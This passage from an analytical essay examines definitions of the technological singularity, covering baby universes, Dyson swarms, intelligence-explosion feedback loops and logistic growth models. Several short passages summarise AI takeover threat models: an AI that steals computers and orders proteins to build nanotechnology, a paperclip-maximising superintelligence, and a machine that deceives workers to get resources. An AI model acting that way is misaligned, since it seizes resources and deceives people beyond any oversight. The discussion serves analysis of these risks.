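This is a problem for any definition of the singularity as the moment when someone first makes a universe. A collider could make one by accident, and everyone present might think they had produced an ordinary microscopic black hole. The singularity would then have happened without anyone noticing, and life on Earth would go on as before. If baby universes form naturally, making one doesn't require intelligence.

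A definition could require the makers to control the new universe as well as create it, which means being able to observe it and intervene in it. A simulated world would meet this requirement but a baby universe would not, even though only the baby universe belongs to the highest grade of godlike technology. So how much power over spacetime a technology requires is a poor guide to how much its owners can do with it.

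Kurzweil hoped that our descendants would create *and colonise* other universes, so that their intelligence could exceed any finite level. According to Guth, a colonist who set off after the baby universe had formed would fall into the black hole and hit the singularity at its centre without reaching the new universe. Holding the throat open would take negative energy, as with any wormhole that people could travel through.

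Putting the colonists into the seed beforehand wouldn't work either. The seed is far smaller than a proton, and inflation would stretch it by a factor of at least 10²⁵ in every direction. Its volume would grow by a factor of at least 10⁷⁵, which Guth says would dilute any earlier particles until they were negligible.

Life might still arise in the new universe on its own. But its inhabitants would not be our descendants in any ordinary sense, and they could never exchange a message with us. Adding their intelligence to ours would give a larger total without making any civilisation more intelligent. Kurzweil's argument works only if the makers of a universe can reach it, and the known physics of baby universes gives them no way to do so.

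### Universe-making as the destiny of intelligence

Some writers think intelligent life has a role in how universes reproduce. They build on the physicist Lee Smolin's 1992 hypothesis that every black hole produces a universe whose physical constants differ slightly from its parent's. Universes that make many black holes would have many offspring, so after many generations most universes would make many black holes.

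In *The Natural Selection of Universes Containing Intelligent Life* (1995), the cosmologist Edward Harrison argued that intelligent beings, rather than black holes, create new universes and give them constants like those of their own. Only universes that suit intelligent life would therefore produce others. His main evidence was that several constants seem to have values that life needs. If dark energy were much stronger, for example, galaxies could not have formed. He also thought his theory explained why people can understand physics, since minds somewhat like ours would have made the universe.

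Harrison relied on the work of Farhi, Guth and others to show that universe-making was possible in principle, so his theory faces the same difficulties as their work. It also needs offspring that resemble their parents closely but not perfectly. A new universe will have constants identical to ours if its false vacuum decays to the same true vacuum that surrounds us, but they may be nothing like ours if it decays to a different one. The calculations don't provide the small variations that natural selection works on.

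The mathematician Louis Crane built on Smolin's idea by suggesting a practical reason for civilisations to make black holes. Small black holes give off a great deal of energy, so an advanced civilisation might manufacture them as power plants or starship engines, and create universes as a by-product. Crane proposed this "meduso-anthropic principle" in 1994, naming it after jellyfish, which alternate between two forms as universes and civilisations would. In 2009 he and Shawn Westmoreland calculated that a black hole of about 600,000 tonnes would produce 160 million billion watts and last about three and a half years.

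In Crane's proposal, civilisations that make black holes don't need to want a universe or know that they have made one, so the proposal doesn't have to explain why anyone would bother. But astronomers estimate that collapsing stars have already made about 4 × 10¹⁹ black holes in the observable universe. Unless civilisations made a comparable number, selection would favour constants that suit massive stars, whether or not those constants suited life. There is also no evidence that black holes produce universes.

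James Gardner, a lawyer who wrote about cosmology, went further in *Biocosm* (2003). He proposed that life and intelligence are how the universe reproduces, and that its constants work like DNA, carrying the instructions for making more life. Highly evolved minds in the far future would pass these instructions on to a new universe. Gardner said that finding intelligence on other planets, or seeing it evolve repeatedly in unrelated species, would support his hypothesis. But either discovery would fit just as well with intelligence being useful to animals and fairly easy to evolve, so neither would show that the universe has a purpose.

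Clément Vidal calls his version "cosmological artificial selection" in *The Beginning and the End*. The makers choose the constants, so it differs from Smolin's hypothesis roughly as dog breeding differs from natural selection. They might simulate universes first to learn which constants to choose, so Vidal's plan combines Lem's project with Farhi and Guth's. He thinks civilisations would have a strong motive, since their own universe will eventually run out of usable energy and a new one would let evolution continue. The makers could not escape into the new universe, so they would be acting for the sake of others whose existence they could never confirm.

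Harrison, Gardner and Vidal all appeal to the apparent fine-tuning of the constants, but this fine-tuning has other possible explanations. There may be a vast number of universes with random constants, in which case observers will find themselves in one that allows observers. Or a deeper theory may show that the constants could not have been different. The first makers also need explaining, because they must have evolved in a universe that no one designed, and ours could be another such universe.

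None of these accounts makes universe-making the defining feature of a technological singularity. In them, intelligence eventually makes universes, perhaps billions of years after the first superhuman mind appears, and in Crane's version this may happen without anyone noticing.

### Smart's inward turn

The futurist John Smart expects advanced civilisations to leave the visible universe without necessarily making a new one. In his "transcension hypothesis", published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2012, they build smaller, denser and more efficient structures until their surroundings approach the density of a black hole. Kurzweil predicts that they will spread through space instead.

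Smart's evidence is a long-running trend towards smaller scales. Life began on a planet's surface, intelligence developed in brains, which are much smaller, and engineers have kept shrinking the parts of computers. The energy flowing through each kilogram has also risen. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a human brain uses about 15 and a computer chip uses far more. Smart also thinks other civilisations have all turned inward, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them.

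This explanation requires almost every civilisation to behave the same way. A single one that preferred to expand could send probes across the galaxy within some millions of years, and we would probably see the results. Smart answers that civilisations have little choice, because they turn inward as part of their development, much as an embryo grows in stages. But he has only one civilisation to generalise from, ours, and it is still sending probes outwards. We would also expect the same silence if there were no other civilisations nearby.

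The physics of computing only partly supports the idea that denser is better. Packing a computer's parts closer together lets them exchange signals faster. But Lloyd's limit on a computer's speed depends on its energy, not its size, so squeezing a one-kilogram computer into a black hole would not raise that limit, and would cut the computer's memory from about 10³¹ bits to about 4 × 10¹⁶. A civilisation that wanted to last would also have to stay outside the horizon of even a large black hole. Anyone who crossed the horizon of the one at the centre of our galaxy would reach the singularity in about a minute by their own clock.

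Smart's definition of the singularity doesn't mention black holes. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quotes him as expecting an irreversible change some 20 to 140 years from now, in which local technology develops fully autonomously, surpasses humans in mental complexity, or improves itself almost instantly by our standards. A civilisation that then spread across the galaxy would still have had a singularity by this definition, and only Smart's prediction that civilisations turn inward would be wrong.

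## The argument from superintelligence to godlike technology

Like Smart, many writers define the singularity by machine intelligence and leave power over matter out of the definition. Most of them still expect that power to follow. They rarely give their reasoning in full, but it seems to have five premises:

1. Machines will surpass humans at every intellectual task.
2. Inventing technology is an intellectual task.
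3. So technology will advance towards the limits of physics.
4. Those limits permit someone to reorganise matter on an astronomical scale.
5. Technology will approach those limits quickly.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that machines will be better inventors than people. Premise 3 is a much stronger claim, because a machine could out-invent every human engineer and still never come close to what physics allows. Premise 4 is about what is possible. If all five are true, machines will soon be able to take planets apart, but it doesn't follow that any of them will want to.

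### Who holds which premises

Good argued for premises 1 and 2, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way", but his argument doesn't involve planets or the limits of physics.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. On this definition, accepting premise 1 more or less means accepting premise 2. Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, because machines would help to build better machines and could copy skills directly from one another. But he didn't predict that technology would approach the limits of physics. He mentioned the speed of light only as a reason computing power can't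 grow exponentially for ever.

Five years later, Bostrom (2003) made nearly the whole argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the first superintelligence would probably develop "speedily" any technology we can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing, uploading, and self-replicating interstellar probes. He also imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which turned first the Earth and then increasing amounts of space into paperclip factories.

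Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computers. It becomes clever enough to work out how proteins fold, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and the scenario ends when it has nanotechnology, the first grade of godlike technology, soon afterwards. In his comment for the 1998 symposium, he had gone further, writing that he wouldn't be surprised if the Earth and Sun began turning into computing elements the next day.

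| Premise | Good | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2003 | Yudkowsky, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines surpass humans | Yes | Yes | As a serious possibility | Yes |
| 2. Inventing is an intellectual task | Yes, for designing machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Technology nears the limits of physics | No | No | Yes, for foreseeable technology | As far as nanotechnology |
| 4. Matter on an astronomical scale | No | No | Yes | No |
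| 5. Quickly | For intelligence | For intelligence | Yes | Yes |

In 2003, Bostrom used "singularity hypothesis" for the possibility that superintelligence will emerge suddenly, perhaps within days of human-level AI. Even in this version, godlike technology is an expected result. Vinge likewise called very fast technological progress "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

### Can machines take over inventing?

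In his replies to the symposium, Vinge described a way for premise 1 to fail, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that computer chips improve exponentially.) He imagined that the effectiveness of the best possible software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under this rule, making a computer a million times more powerful might only double what its software could achieve:

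log(10¹²) ÷ log(10⁶) = 2

Engineers would keep trying to build very large systems and failing, and human-level AI would never arrive.

Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, but he suggested a sign to watch for. He would bet on the rule if engineers went on specifying exactly what each system should do, and on the singularity if they turned to less predictable methods, more like those of biology. The leading AI systems today are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing line by line, so Vinge's sign now points towards the singularity.

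The usual objection to premise 2 is that inventing takes more than thought. Yudkowsky writes that mathematicians can work as fast as they can think, but particle physicists have to wait for accelerators and astronomers for time on telescopes. He says that doubling the speed of every astronomer's mind would only make them more frustrated.

He thinks most research is less like astronomy than this suggests, because most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep. If equipment were the main limit, nobody would leave it idle. This is good evidence that tireless researchers would speed up most laboratories, but perhaps not by much. A laboratory that opens for 40 hours a week could use its equipment about four times as much by never closing, but after that the equipment would be the limit.

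Yudkowsky expects machines to respond by investing in faster equipment, though he accepts that building it would take time. Premise 2 therefore seems right about the intellectual part of inventing. The rest would still have to happen in laboratories and factories, and would affect how fast inventions arrived.

### How close to the limits?

Premise 3 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If technology keeps improving for long enough, it should come close to whatever limits exist, a condition Bostrom calls technological maturity. Yudkowsky observes that every future technology people have imagined so far seems to be within the grasp of human-level minds, though he doesn't conclude that greater intelligence wouldn't help. Human engineers might reach technological maturity in ten thousand years. Superintelligence matters mostly because it could make this happen much sooner.

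In the first comment in the symposium Hanson edited, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford attacked the idea that progress can run away like this. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there always is one. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Equipment breaks, power supplies fail, and people get in the way.

The mathematics supports him, up to a point. Let x be the level of technology and x′ the rate at which it grows, and suppose that

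x′ = x².

If x starts at 1, it becomes infinite at t = 1. Now add a small resistive term:

x′ = x² − εx³

Growth now stops when x reaches 1/ε, so x is never infinite. But if ε is one millionth, technology still improves a millionfold before it levels off, and most of the improvement happens almost exactly when x would have become infinite. Resistance rules out a mathematical singularity, which Vinge never predicted. To rule out godlike technology, Benford would have to show that the resistance is strong, but he doesn't estimate its size in his comment.

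His other point is harder to answer. He thought a small group might take off beyond everyone else's view but would still have physical needs and have to protect itself from an envious humanity, so its physical power would depend on dealing with the rest of us. The philosopher Max More made a similar point in his comment. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, most of which would move at their usual pace.

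Vinge replied to Benford that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure. Which of them is right depends on how much machines can do without people. AI companies currently rely on human workers to run mines, power stations and chip factories. A machine with brilliant designs but no robots would have to pay, persuade or deceive those workers. If robots could run the whole supply chain, Benford's objection would be much weaker, although governments might still refuse to allow it.

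### Taking Mercury apart

The case for premise 4 is unusually concrete. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how a civilisation could begin to colonise every galaxy within its reach, using only known physics. It assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can automate any task a person can perform. The first assumption makes self-copying machines plausible, because living things copy themselves. The second means that a job's size is no obstacle, because machines can build more machines.

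The civilisation would first surround the Sun with a "Dyson swarm", a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg propose making the collectors from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 80 minutes, so the slow part is building enough collectors to catch it. The plan is to use each batch of collectors to power the making of the next. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and assumes that:

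- the collectors deliver a third of the energy that reaches them;
- a tenth of the delivered energy goes into throwing material into space;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- turning material into working collectors takes five years.

On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material in five years to make about 670 more square kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this feedback would use up the whole planet in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. If every step took ten times as long, it would take about three centuries.

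The swarm would then power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fired self-copying probes at other galaxies. The part of each probe that copied itself would weigh 30 grams. That sounds absurdly light, but the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. A probe would also need a rocket to slow down when it arrived, so its mass at launch depends on the type of rocket:

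| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to launch all the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of light speed | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion rockets. Armstrong and Sandberg allow two probes for each galaxy, in case one hits a grain of dust, which makes about 1.52 billion probes. At 80% of light speed, an object's energy of motion is two thirds of its mass times c², so the total is

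1.52 × 10⁹ × 15,000 kg × ⅔c² ≈ 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors deliver a third of that and the launchers waste half of what they receive, launching all the probes takes about six hours.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest part of the design. Both involve exponentials, so small errors have large effects. If the fission rocket were half as efficient as they assume, the mass needed at launch would rise from about 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000. The amount of dust matters most at 99% of light speed, where hitting a particle of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. They allow 40 probes for each galaxy at that speed. With ten times as much dust, each of the most distant galaxies would require about 700 trillion probes.

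The plan would still work if some of its other assumptions were wrong. In case nobody can make a 30-gram replicator, Armstrong and Sandberg also consider one of 500 tonnes, the mass of a design from 1980. Launching these would take about 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket, but that is still very little time compared with the age of a galaxy.

Premise 4 therefore looks secure, at least for a single star and its planets. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, but no known law of physics forbids one. The plan also doesn't require superintelligence. Its machines have to mine, build and replicate without human help, which they could do without being better than people at philosophy or mathematics.

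Sending probes to other galaxies requires someone to want to do it. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this is likely because different groups would have different reasons. Some people would want to spread life through the universe, and others might want to escape from a government. The government might then send probes everywhere to stop them, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. A single group with enough energy could send the probes, so preventing this would require everyone in a civilisation to agree, or be made to agree, to stay at home. This argument is stronger for sending probes than for rebuilding whole galaxies, because probes sent to keep watch could leave nearly everything as they found it.

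### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, is the most useful recent analysis for premise 5. It distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, designing better computer chips, or controlling robots that build more chip factories. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the software uses it.

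| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new AI system | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | 10⁵ times, or 10¹⁴ using all the Sun's energy |

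Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software work first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data. Chip design would probably come next. Chip production would come last, because it involves many kinds of physical work and robotics has progressed slowly. If better software alone isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, adding better chips might be. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip design, and about 90% if it also improves chip production.

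Chip production is the slowest loop but also the most likely to keep accelerating. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, as long as raw materials last. Any improvement in the robots makes growth even faster. Software progress is less certain to keep accelerating, since the next improvement may be much harder to find than the last.

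This order matters for godlike technology because the fastest kind of intelligence explosion gives the least direct control over matter. Better software can run on existing chips, so an intelligence explosion in software could happen without any new mining or construction. Only the third loop involves mining and building on a large scale, and it has the longest delays. The last part of its growth, from 10⁵ to 10¹⁴, comes from using all the energy the Sun gives off, which would take something like Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm.

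The delays also count against Bostrom's suggestion that superintelligence might emerge within days of human-level AI. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because training a new system takes about three months and computing power is limited. They do think progress could eventually become extremely fast, with effective compute doubling every day or so. They cite fruit flies as evidence that physical things can multiply that fast, since one pair could in principle become about 200 adults in eight days, each with a new brain. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and chips, which can, may take longer to make.

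### Diminishing returns

Walsh, who doubted that speed alone brings intelligence, also argues that improvements will get smaller. Suppose that each generation of machines gains half as much intelligence as the generation before it gained. Starting from 1, the total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2,

so the machines never become more than twice as intelligent as the first one, however many generations they design. Yudkowsky considers a similar possibility, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which the returns to an AI's work on itself grow only as the logarithm of the work it puts in.

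Whether this happens depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose that the quality of AI software is proportional to all the research ever done on it, raised to some power r. If AI does the research, and works faster as the software improves, then each doubling of the total research takes

2^(1−r)

times as long as the previous one. When r is more than 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues report an estimate of 1.2, which makes each doubling 13% shorter than the last. But the range goes from 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 each doubling would take about half as long again as the last. Their 50% for software reflects this uncertainty. All of their percentages also leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower.

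In his comment for the symposium, Hanson pointed out that intelligence had already been improving without any sign of an explosion. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips did not improve any faster, because designing them also became harder. Yudkowsky's answer is that people couldn't use these gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could get more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms. This difference makes history a poor guide to r, but it doesn't show that r is greater than 1.

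Diminishing returns weaken premise 5 more than premise 3. Technology has improved enormously in the last thousand years, though human brains have hardly changed. If Walsh is right and machines level off at twice our intelligence, they could still keep inventing until nothing was left to invent. They might still approach the limits of physics, but later than Bostrom expected.

### Waiting for experiments and factories

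Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942, to show how much delays matter. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If they had all appeared immediately, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. But about 0.6% of them came out late, and without those the average was only

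1.0006 × 0.994 ≈ 0.9946,

which is too low to keep the reaction going. The few late neutrons therefore set the pace for the whole reactor. An AI that couldn't keep improving without new instruments or chips would similarly have to wait for them, however fast it was at everything else.

The protein laboratories in Yudkowsky's scenario take about 72 hours to fill an order, and thinking faster doesn't shorten this kind of wait. To an AI that thought a million times faster than a human, those three days would feel like about 8,000 years. It could plan in that time, but it couldn't find out whether the proteins worked until they arrived.

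Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence wouldn't need many such waits. It could learn far more than we do from data that people have already collected, and it could use existing tools. He thought that if someone solved protein structure prediction by reasoning alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins, and six years later molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This suggests that protein structure was a smaller part of the problem than his scenario implies, though it doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and couldn't design a molecular factory.

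### Which grade the argument reaches

The argument reaches the first grade of godlike technology only if chemistry allows molecular machines to build far more than living cells do, and greater intelligence wouldn't change what chemistry allows. Writers on AI still take the possibility seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, lists nanotechnology, bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers that fast progress could bring.

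The argument is strongest for the second grade, and especially for a single solar system. Once robots can mine, build and copy themselves without human help, Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest they could surround the Sun with collectors within decades, or a few centuries if the work went badly. It is much less certain how soon robots will be able to do this, because that depends on the slowest of the three loops and on whether people allow it.

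Expansion beyond the solar system would not be quick in any ordinary sense. A civilisation might launch its probes in six hours, but at 80% of light speed they would take about three million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and the most distant ones would travel for billions of years. Even a finished swarm built from Mercury would leave nearly all the matter in the solar system where it was, because Mercury contains about a hundredth of one per cent of the mass of the Sun's planets. Anyone who defines the singularity as the rebuilding of galaxies should expect it millions of years after the first superintelligence, even if all five premises are true.

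The argument does not by itself reach the third grade. For that, premise 4 would have to be that physics permits making a universe, and nobody knows whether it does. A superintelligence might settle the question sooner than human physicists, but the answer could be no. Taken literally, Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would develop any technology we can foresee includes baby universes, which physicists have been writing about since the 1980s. But people have also imagined perpetual motion machines for centuries, and no amount of intelligence will produce one.

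## Two definitions that leave godlike technology out

The argument from superintelligence presents godlike technology as something that might follow from the singularity. Two of Sandberg's three versions don't mention it even as a result. These are the inflexion point, which is about how fast technology changes, and the prediction horizon, which is about what people can foresee. Both still have implications for godlike technology. If technology stops improving, the level it has reached could be very high. And if nobody can foresee anything beyond a certain date, nobody can foresee godlike technology there, so it is hard to predict both.

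### The moment of fastest change

Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, define the Singularity as the moment when progress is fastest, and they give it that name because it happens only once in human history. They describe a feedback loop in which a new technology such as agriculture supports more people, and more people invent the next technology sooner. They expect progress to slow down as it approaches limits set by the speed of light and Planck's constant, so it must be fastest at some moment in between.

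Sandberg connects the idea with the logistic equation:

X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it grows, K is the most that anyone could ever know, and r is a constant. The equation suits a world with a finite number of useful facts, which get harder to find as fewer remain. If K is 100 and r is 0.001 per year, the figures are:

| Knowledge (X) | Still to learn (K − X) | Growth per year (X′) |
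|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 75 | 1.875 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 75 | 25 | 1.875 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.099 |

Growth is slow at first because there is little knowledge to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to find. The peak comes exactly half way, as a rearrangement shows:

(K − X)X = K²/4 − (X − K/2)²

The last term is a square, so it can only reduce the total. Growth is therefore fastest when that term is zero, at X = K/2.

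In this example, knowledge doubles about every seven years early on and takes 44 years to rise from 10 to 90. People alive when growth is fastest might not notice the peak, because the growth rate stays within 4% of its maximum during the eight years that knowledge takes to rise from 40 to 60.

Krieger and colleagues give about 2035 as the most common guess for the "near edge" of the Singularity. Their main argument for the timing compares brains with computers. In 1998, one engineer's pay could buy computers with about a 50,000th of the raw power of a human brain. If computers doubled in value for money every two years, they would catch up in about 32 years, and the world's total brainpower would then begin to rise steeply. That rise could reach its fastest point decades after it begins.

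### Modis's milestones

Sandberg lists the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis as a proponent of the inflexion-point definition. Modis expects change to peak and then slow down, but he doesn't call the peak a singularity. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) presents the slowdown as what may happen instead of one. His disagreement with the Extropians could therefore be only about the word "singularity".

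Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, comes closer to the definition Sandberg had in mind. Simple curves fitted to the pace of evolution over billions of years become infinite in about 2027. Korotayev thinks this date probably marks an inflexion point, after which the pace will slow.

Modis has tried to date the peak from lists of milestones in history. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, assumes that the greatest milestones are about equally important, and that

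importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone.

In Modis's analysis, a milestone added more complexity if the next one followed sooner. He combined 13 lists of milestones, from the Big Bang to the present, and fitted a logistic and an exponential curve to them. The logistic curve fitted better and put the fastest growth of complexity at around 1990.

In a later update, Modis notes that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which appeared. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone for about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis dates the AI milestone to 2023, so by his own reckoning at least part of the cluster came about ten years early.

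The 2026 paper uses 14 milestones, beginning with the control of fire, and puts the peak at about the present. The estimated peak has moved by roughly thirty years in the 24 years between the two papers, though the different list may explain some of the change. The evidence for a peak is also thin. In Modis's list, the last three waits between milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years. He expects the next milestone in about 2050, 27 years after AI. He forecasts that AI will add more complexity than the internet did, but on his formula this means only that the wait after AI will be a year shorter than the wait after the internet.

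Modis also suggests in this paper that complexity is at its peak and will soon fall. However, his figures measure the complexity that each milestone *adds*. If the additions get smaller but stay above zero, complexity will keep rising, only more slowly.

Early data give little indication of where an S-curve will level off. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that the term that eventually slows growth may be undetectable at the start. In the example above, knowledge grows by 0.099 a year when X is 1. If K were 1,000 instead of 100, and r were a tenth as large, knowledge would grow by 0.0999 a year. Nobody could measure human knowledge well enough to detect the difference.

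Modis's work on population shows how large the errors can be. A logistic curve fitted to world population since 1950 levels off at around 9 billion, but one he fitted to population since the time of Christ levels off at 1,750 billion. He attached an uncertainty of up to 75% to the larger figure, which is far too little to reconcile the two. He also wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. It has since passed 90% in both. Modis did expect a new wave of growth after a pause, but if a new curve can always start where the last one ended, reaching a ceiling doesn't show that growth is over.

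### What lies at the ceiling

Under the logistic model, Sandberg describes the singularity as a historically very brief transition from a pre-technological state to a "maximally advanced state". That advanced state could include godlike technology, as part of what people can do when X is close to its limit, K.

Bostrom's term "technological maturity" describes that final state. A technologically mature civilisation has nearly all the economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. "Nearly" suits a logistic curve, which gets ever closer to K without reaching it. The powers a mature civilisation has depend on what physics allows, so it can probably make baby universes, but only if they are physically possible to make. Maturity also concerns what a civilisation is able to do, so a mature one might know how to take apart every planet in the galaxy and never do it.

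Sandberg's X measures knowledge rather than technology. People could learn everything about building a Dyson swarm before they began mining Mercury. Still, knowledge is necessary, so the model can show when a technology might first become possible. With the figures used earlier, a technology that needed 30% of all possible knowledge would become possible about eight years before the inflexion point, and one that needed 90% would become possible 22 years after it. We can't tell from the inflexion point alone which technologies will exist by then.

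The result is different if X measures power. At the inflexion point, X is half of K, so power can double only once more. If computing followed a logistic curve up to Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter, progress would be fastest at half the limit, or 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A civilisation with such computers would probably have many of the powers that physics allows, so godlike technology would come before the singularity.

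Modis's ceiling is much lower. If growth is fastest now, as much complexity remains to be added as people have added since they tamed fire. Nothing suggests that this would include rebuilding the galaxy. In his 2012 chapter, he compares an exponential curve with the S-curve it resembles early on. When the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher than the S-curve, and the two are easy to tell apart. From this and a few historical examples, he argues that a trend that already seriously affects society can grow by at most a factor of about 14 before it levels off.

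Computers are a counterexample if physics sets their ceiling. They have already changed most people's lives, yet they run at far less than a trillionth of Lloyd's limit. Modis could reply, perhaps correctly, that something else, such as cost, will stop them much sooner, but a trend's present effect on society doesn't show how close it is to its ceiling.

### A definition without a thesis

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky quoted the Extropians as defining the singularity as the inflexion point, the time when technological development is fastest. He objected that this is only a definition and asked what else makes that moment interesting. He thought a real thesis needed separate premises and conclusions, as in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

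Krieger and colleagues do give an argument, but it shows only that the rate of growth will peak. Any growth that begins and ends slowly is fastest at some point, regardless of what happens at that point. If the rate of invention had peaked in 1900 and then gradually declined, 1900 would have been the singularity by this definition.

The more informative claims need extra assumptions. We have to assume a single S-curve to say that the peak comes only once, but Modis breaks large S-curves into chains of small ones, each with its own peak. We also have to assume a symmetrical curve to say that the peak comes halfway to the ceiling. On the Gompertz curve, another common S-shape, growth is fastest at about 37% of the ceiling.

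Some writers have added their own thesis. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, notes that individual technologies speed up, pass an inflexion point and mature, and asks whether global society will do the same and how it might then be organised. Modis observes that living things and societies have flourished while complexity was increasing, and warns that they may do less well when it declines. He suggests living more simply and consuming less to delay the decline. These are claims about consequences, as Yudkowsky wanted, but someone could reject them all and still keep the definition.

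### Predicting a smarter mind

The prediction horizon does come with an argument. Yudkowsky, who attributes the idea to Vinge, states the strong version in the same post. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.
2. Similarly, to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as intelligent as it is.
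3. Once superhuman minds exist, the future will depend on what they do.
4. So the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.

The first step is roughly right about exact moves. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play them yourself and be as strong as Deep Blue. But step 4 is about predictions of every kind. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers couldn't have beaten him themselves, but they knew it would try to checkmate him because they had built it to do that.

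Failing to foresee a move is also different from failing to understand it. David Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, points out that people can watch the superhuman chess program AlphaZero and mostly follow its play. He is less sure about Go, where AlphaGo's move 37 in a 2016 game surprised experts. The move may have been beyond human understanding, or just part of a new style that people could learn. If superhuman minds are like chess programs, people might fail to predict events but still understand them afterwards.

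Vinge gave up most of the strong version when he replied to his critics in 1998. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued progress, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still felt drawn to the stronger claim, but had come to find a milder picture more plausible. In that picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but it would draw on an unconscious part that was vastly better at handling information. Such a being would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object to the new wording.

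### A horizon that moves

In 1997 a member of the Extropians mailing list defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that under this definition, the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if change accelerated enormously and computing power exploded as everyone else expected. He thought "the horizon" would be a more accurate name for this point.

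Krieger and colleagues add that this kind of singularity should recede as time passes. If people can always see twenty years ahead, the horizon will stay twenty years away and nobody will reach it. It can arrive only if foresight shrinks to ten years, then five, then one. Vinge avoids this problem by tying the horizon to the creation of superhuman intelligence, which happens on the same date for everyone, but unpredictability then becomes only an expected result of that event.

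### What nobody could know

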